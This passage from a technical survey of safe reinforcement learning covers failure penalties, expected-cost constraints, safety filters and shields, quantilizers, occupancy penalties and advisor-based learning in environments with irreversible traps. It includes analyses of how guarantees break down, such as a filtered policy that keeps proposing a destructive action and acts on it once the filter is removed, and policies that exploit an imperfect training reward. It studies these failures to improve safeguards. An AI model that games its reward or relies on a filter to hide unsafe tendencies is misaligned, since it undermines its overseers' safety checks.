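Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, consider random environments without discounting, in which every run ends in either a goal or a failure. Let D be the largest expected number of steps to the end. Their measure of controllability, c, compares the chances of ending safely under two different policies. It takes the state where these chances differ most, and then the pair of policies for which this largest difference is smallest. They propose a penalty of

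(R_max − R_min) × D/c

The reasoning resembles the derivation above with ε = 0. If rewards range from negative to positive values, a riskier policy can earn at most (R_max − R_min) × D more than the safest one. In some state, its probability of failure is also at least c higher, so a penalty above (R_max − R_min) × D / c outweighs the gain. With rewards between −0.1 and 1, D = 50 and c = 0.1, the penalty must exceed 550. The more randomness weakens the controller's influence, the larger the penalty has to be.

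Nangue Tasse and colleagues also wrongly claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every reward function. Suppose one action leads directly to a goal with a reward of 1, the other leads directly to a failure, and rewards elsewhere lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1, which is sufficient in such cases but not necessary, because the optimal policy still chooses the goal with a penalty of 0.5.

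Calculating c would require the failure probabilities of all policies. The practical algorithm instead uses the difference between the highest and lowest values the learner has estimated so far, which amounts to setting c to 1. In a grid world where a quarter of the moves go in a random direction, small penalties led to policies that entered lava, and large ones slowed learning.

### Constraints on expected cost

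A constrained MDP removes the need to choose K. It assigns a cost to failures, and the goal is the highest return among policies whose expected discounted cost is at most a budget δ. Lagrangian methods solve this by adjusting a penalty during training until the cost is within the budget. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, this adjustment is often numerically unstable.

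If the cost is 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, the expected discounted cost is exactly F(π). It is also a weighted average of the chance of failing within h steps, over all values of h, with weights that shrink like γ^h. A budget of 1% therefore doesn't limit the chance of failure to 1% at every horizon. For example, the clock-driven controller that always destroys the reactor at step 459 has an expected discounted cost of 0.99%, which is within the budget.

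The cost is also an average over runs and starting states, so the earlier controller, which destroys the reactor in every power failure, has a cost of only 0.01%. Separate budgets for normal and power-failure starts would expose the problem, but only if someone anticipated power failures.

When the cost counts every step spent in a hazard, the average can hide severe runs too. The expected cost is only 0.1 if one run in 1,000 spends 100 steps in the hazard and the rest spend none. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* therefore describes constraints on expected cost as unsuitable when even one failure is unacceptable.

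### Penalties for proposing a dangerous action

The intervention method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced in the section on return gaps, removes V_max from the penalty bound. When a proposed action triggers the safety rule during training, a backup policy takes over the real system, and the episode ends for the learner with a penalty of M.

Suppose every state has at least one action that does not trigger the rule. The learner can then avoid triggering it forever and earn at least 0. An action that triggers the rule has a value of −M, so its action gap is at least M. The performance difference lemma then implies that if a policy has a return gap of ε, its discounted chance of ever triggering the rule is at most ε/M.

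With ε = 1 and M = 100, the limit is 1%. The ordinary failure penalty needed K = 10,000 for nearly the same limit, because a risky action could lead to further rewards before a failure. Here a risky action brings no reward, because the episode ends as soon as the policy proposes it.

The rest of the guarantee depends on the rule, which compares the chance of failure after the proposed action with the chance after the backup policy's action, assuming that the backup policy makes all later choices in both cases. If the rule allows increases of at most η, then by the lemma applied to the failure cost, the supervised policy's failure chance exceeds the backup policy's by at most η/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point. Errors in the risk estimates can add a similar term. Without supervision, the policy's discounted chance of failure is higher by at most another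 ε/M.

The backup policy has to be safe only when it starts from the usual starting states. In a state where it would fail anyway, most actions look no worse than its own, so the rule seldom intervenes and the learner can search for something better. A rule based on absolute risk would stop the learner in those states too.

This safety has a price if good policies trigger the rule. If the best policy triggers it with a discounted chance of P, the learned policy's return may fall short by

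(M + 1/(1−γ)) × P + ε

With M = 100 and P = 1%, the first term is 2 out of a possible 100. Better estimates of risk can reduce P, since the rule then blocks fewer harmless actions.

The condition on alternative actions also matters because, if every action in some state triggers the rule, a policy may steer towards that state when the rewards on the way outweigh the penalty. Such states can exist when the backup policy has an action that the learner lacks, such as an external kill switch.

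### Filters and shields

A safety filter replaces unsafe actions during training and use. Oh and colleagues study the case where the probability of failure must be exactly zero. They start from the largest set of states in which a controller can stay forever without failing. A perfect filter keeps an action if all its possible next states are in this set, and otherwise replaces it with an action that meets this condition.

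In a finite problem, one can find the set by removing the failure states, then repeatedly removing every state where no action is certain to avoid the removed states, until there are no more to remove. For the reactor with the relief valve, the filter lets the controller open the valve but makes it close the valve at the next step.

Under the theorem, learning through a perfect filter is always safe and does not reduce the return the learner can eventually reach. The filter produces only safe actions and leaves every safe action available, so the filtered problem has the same optimal value as the original problem restricted to safe policies. A policy within ε of optimal in the filtered problem is also within ε of the best safe policy when its actions pass through the same filter. This holds from every state in the safe set. In tests on simulated robots, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations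 during training, and final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered learners.

To build a perfect filter, the designer must know which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. Requiring zero probability of danger can also lower the return. If the reactor's fast mode has even a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying it, the filter blocks that mode and the return falls from nearly 100 to 90. If every action carries some risk, the safe set is empty and the theorem does not apply.

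The guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. If the filter replaces the destructive setting with a normal one, proposing the destructive setting has an action gap of zero in the filtered problem. A near-optimal policy could therefore propose it at every step, and such a policy would destroy the reactor as soon as someone switched off the filter. The intervention method avoids this by penalising the proposal itself.

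#### Allowing a small probability of failure

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) allows an undiscounted failure probability of up to p, so late failures count as much as early ones. A fixed list of safe actions is no longer enough, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on the risks the policy takes elsewhere. The paper's shield, a common term for such a restriction on actions, therefore adds a risk allowance to the state.

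The allowance starts at p. With each action, the policy also assigns an allowance to every possible next state. The average of these new allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current allowance, and each new allowance must be at least the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from that state.

Suppose the allowance is 1% and an action leads with probability 10% to a hazardous area, where even the most careful policy fails 5% of the time. The policy must assign at least 5% to that area, which uses 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of the allowance. That leaves at most 0.5%, so the policy can assign at most 0.5%/0.9, or about 0.56%, to the other outcome.

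A failure state has an allowance of 100%, since failure is certain there. An allowance that starts at 1%, for example, and never rises on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100%. Every policy that obeys the shield therefore fails with probability at most p, even an untrained one. The best of these policies also has a return arbitrarily close to the best return among all policies that satisfy the constraint, if the estimates of the lowest failure probabilities are accurate enough.

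Those estimates must not be too low. Ordinary value iteration approaches the failure probabilities from below, so stopping it early would understate the risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use variants that guarantee an upper bound. They need the transition probabilities relevant to safety, but not the rewards.

#### Shields for unknown environments

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) examines what is possible with less knowledge. Its method trains one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the chance of failure. At each step, the backup policy replaces the task policy's action if that action's risk exceeds a limit. The limits for all steps add up to the total permitted probability of failure.

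| What the designer knows | How the method estimates risk | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| all transition probabilities | exact calculation | safety from the start of training |
| no transition probabilities | a model fitted to observed transitions | statistical, given enough data |
| no transition probabilities | a directly learned risk estimate | convergence in the long run |

For an episode of 1,000 steps and a total risk limit of 1%, dividing the limit equally allows a risk of 0.001% at each step. The task policy then can't take an action with a risk of 0.5%, even if it takes no other risks. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could allow such an action once, because the policy can use more of the total limit at the steps where doing so is most useful.

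The method also handles rules that depend on the past, such as one that forbids leaving a valve open for two steps in a row. A small automaton tracks how close the system is to breaking the rule, and the automaton's state becomes part of the system's state.

### Limits on departures from a trusted policy

The methods so far need someone to define failure. Another approach assumes that an existing policy is safe enough and limits how much more often a new policy may do things the existing one rarely does. The ratio of the two frequencies works like a coverage coefficient, with the trusted policy in place of the training data.

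Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by the training reward, keeps the top share q and picks one of these at random, with the same relative probabilities as the trusted policy.

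A quantilizer cannot raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. If harm is never negative, expected harm also rises by at most that factor, whatever the harm is and however badly the training reward measures it. For example, the reactor's unusable product appeared once in a million records, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates those records would choose it at most once in 10,000 decisions, instead of at every step.

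This limit weakens quickly if harm requires a sequence of decisions. With q = 0.9 at each of 100 decisions, the probability of a particular sequence may rise by a factor of about 38,000 (1/0.9¹⁰⁰). Choosing among complete plans keeps the factor at 1/q, but the agent then has to rank them in advance.

The guarantee also limits what the agent can achieve. If the trusted policy finds an excellent plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 uses it at most once in 10 million. If the trusted policy causes a disaster in one run out of 1,000, the same quantilizer may do so in as many as one out of ten.

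#### Penalising changes in occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), limit changes in occupancy instead of fixing a maximum ratio. They measure the change by χ², the same measure used in the section on wrong rewards to bound the loss from an imperfectly correlated reward. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty on this change has strength σ√(1−r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the training reward under the reference policy and r is its correlation with the intended reward. A perfectly correlated reward therefore needs no penalty.

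Limiting χ² also restricts visits to dangerous states directly. If the reference policy has an occupancy of b in a set of states, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the new policy's occupancy there is at most

b + √(χ² × b(1−b))

With b equal to one in a million and χ² = 2, the limit is about 0.14%. It holds for every set of states, including those nobody has identified as dangerous. For rare states it is weaker than a limit based on a maximum ratio, since a maximum ratio of 100 would give 0.01%.

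Many training methods instead penalise changes in the action probabilities. A small change in these probabilities can greatly change which states the system visits. Suppose the reference policy uses the reactor's destructive setting with probability 1 in 100,000 per step, and the new policy uses it with probability 1 in 1,000. In the intact state, the KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.004, but the occupancy of the destroyed state rises from 0.1% to 9%, and χ² is about 8.

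In the experiments in *Correlated Proxies*, penalising occupancy led to better performance under the intended reward in every environment. Penalties on action probabilities were hard to tune in some environments, because a penalty strong enough to stop the policy from exploiting the training reward also stopped it from improving. The χ² penalty tended to be less sensitive to its strength than a KL penalty on occupancy.

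### Learning when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner without a model, a filter or a trusted policy cannot have a general guarantee against permanent failure. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves this with two environments. In the first, action a earns 1 at every step, while action b leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The second swaps the two actions. A learner has no information about which environment it is in before its first choice, so in one of them it enters the trap with probability at least one half. With γ = 0.99, its expected loss there is at least about half of V_max.

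Many theorems avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode. Others divide a single long run into episodes and compare the learner in each episode with the best policy from its current state. A trap then counts as a loss only in the episode when the learner enters it. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind for a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

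The asymptotically optimal agents discussed earlier face a similar danger, because they have to keep trying everything. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* traces this to the requirement that their return gap vanish in every computable environment. Whatever such an agent has observed, some computable environment fits those observations but would give near-maximal rewards forever once the agent completed a sequence of actions it hasn't tried. If each test of such a sequence has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 tests is at most about 0.004%.

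#### The low-stakes condition

In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers the special case in which no single decision matters much. He uses it to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of making a model pursue the objective reliably in every situation. The note *low vs high stakes alignment* defines the case more exactly by limiting how much any one action can change the value if the system acts as intended afterwards, and it assumes that developers keep retraining the system on recent data.

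This limit is an action gap measured under the intended reward. If every gap is at most 0.01 and retraining corrects a new kind of mistake within 1,000 decisions, that mistake causes a total loss of at most 10. An average guarantee is then enough, because no single rare state can cause a large loss.

The larger the gap, the faster correction has to be. If each step of wear lowers the reactor's remaining value of 100 by 1, a hundred steps can destroy it, so retraining every 1,000 steps would be too late even though no single decision had high stakes. The destructive valve setting has a gap of 100, which violates the condition, so the condition offers no protection against it.

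#### Asking an advisor

Kosoy's own solution lets the learner delegate any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run, and must choose a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability, but may otherwise perform poorly. Always delegating is therefore safe but may lose a fixed share of the return.

The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It regularly samples one according to their current probabilities and follows the policy that is optimal under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it delegates to the advisor. An action that passes the check cannot lead into a trap unless the learner has discarded the true hypothesis, and the proof bounds the probability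 of that mistake.

As the horizon grows, the loss as a share of V_max shrinks like (1−γ)^{1/4}, while the typical number of delegations grows like 1/(1−γ)^{1/4}. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the relative loss is therefore 10 times smaller and the typical number of delegations is 10 times larger.

The constants are large. Suppose there are 10 hypotheses and four actions, the advisor chooses an optimal action at least 10% of the time, and Kosoy's measure of the loss from a recoverable mistake is 9. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound rules nothing out until the effective horizon exceeds about 300 million steps. The condition on the advisor is also strict, since a person who makes one fatal mistake in a million decisions does not meet it.

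*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from doing so. The theorem covers every computable environment instead of a finite list of MDPs, and it doesn't require the mentor to avoid fatal mistakes. The guarantee is weaker in exchange. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers, but it isn't guaranteed to approach the optimal policy. In a small test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.
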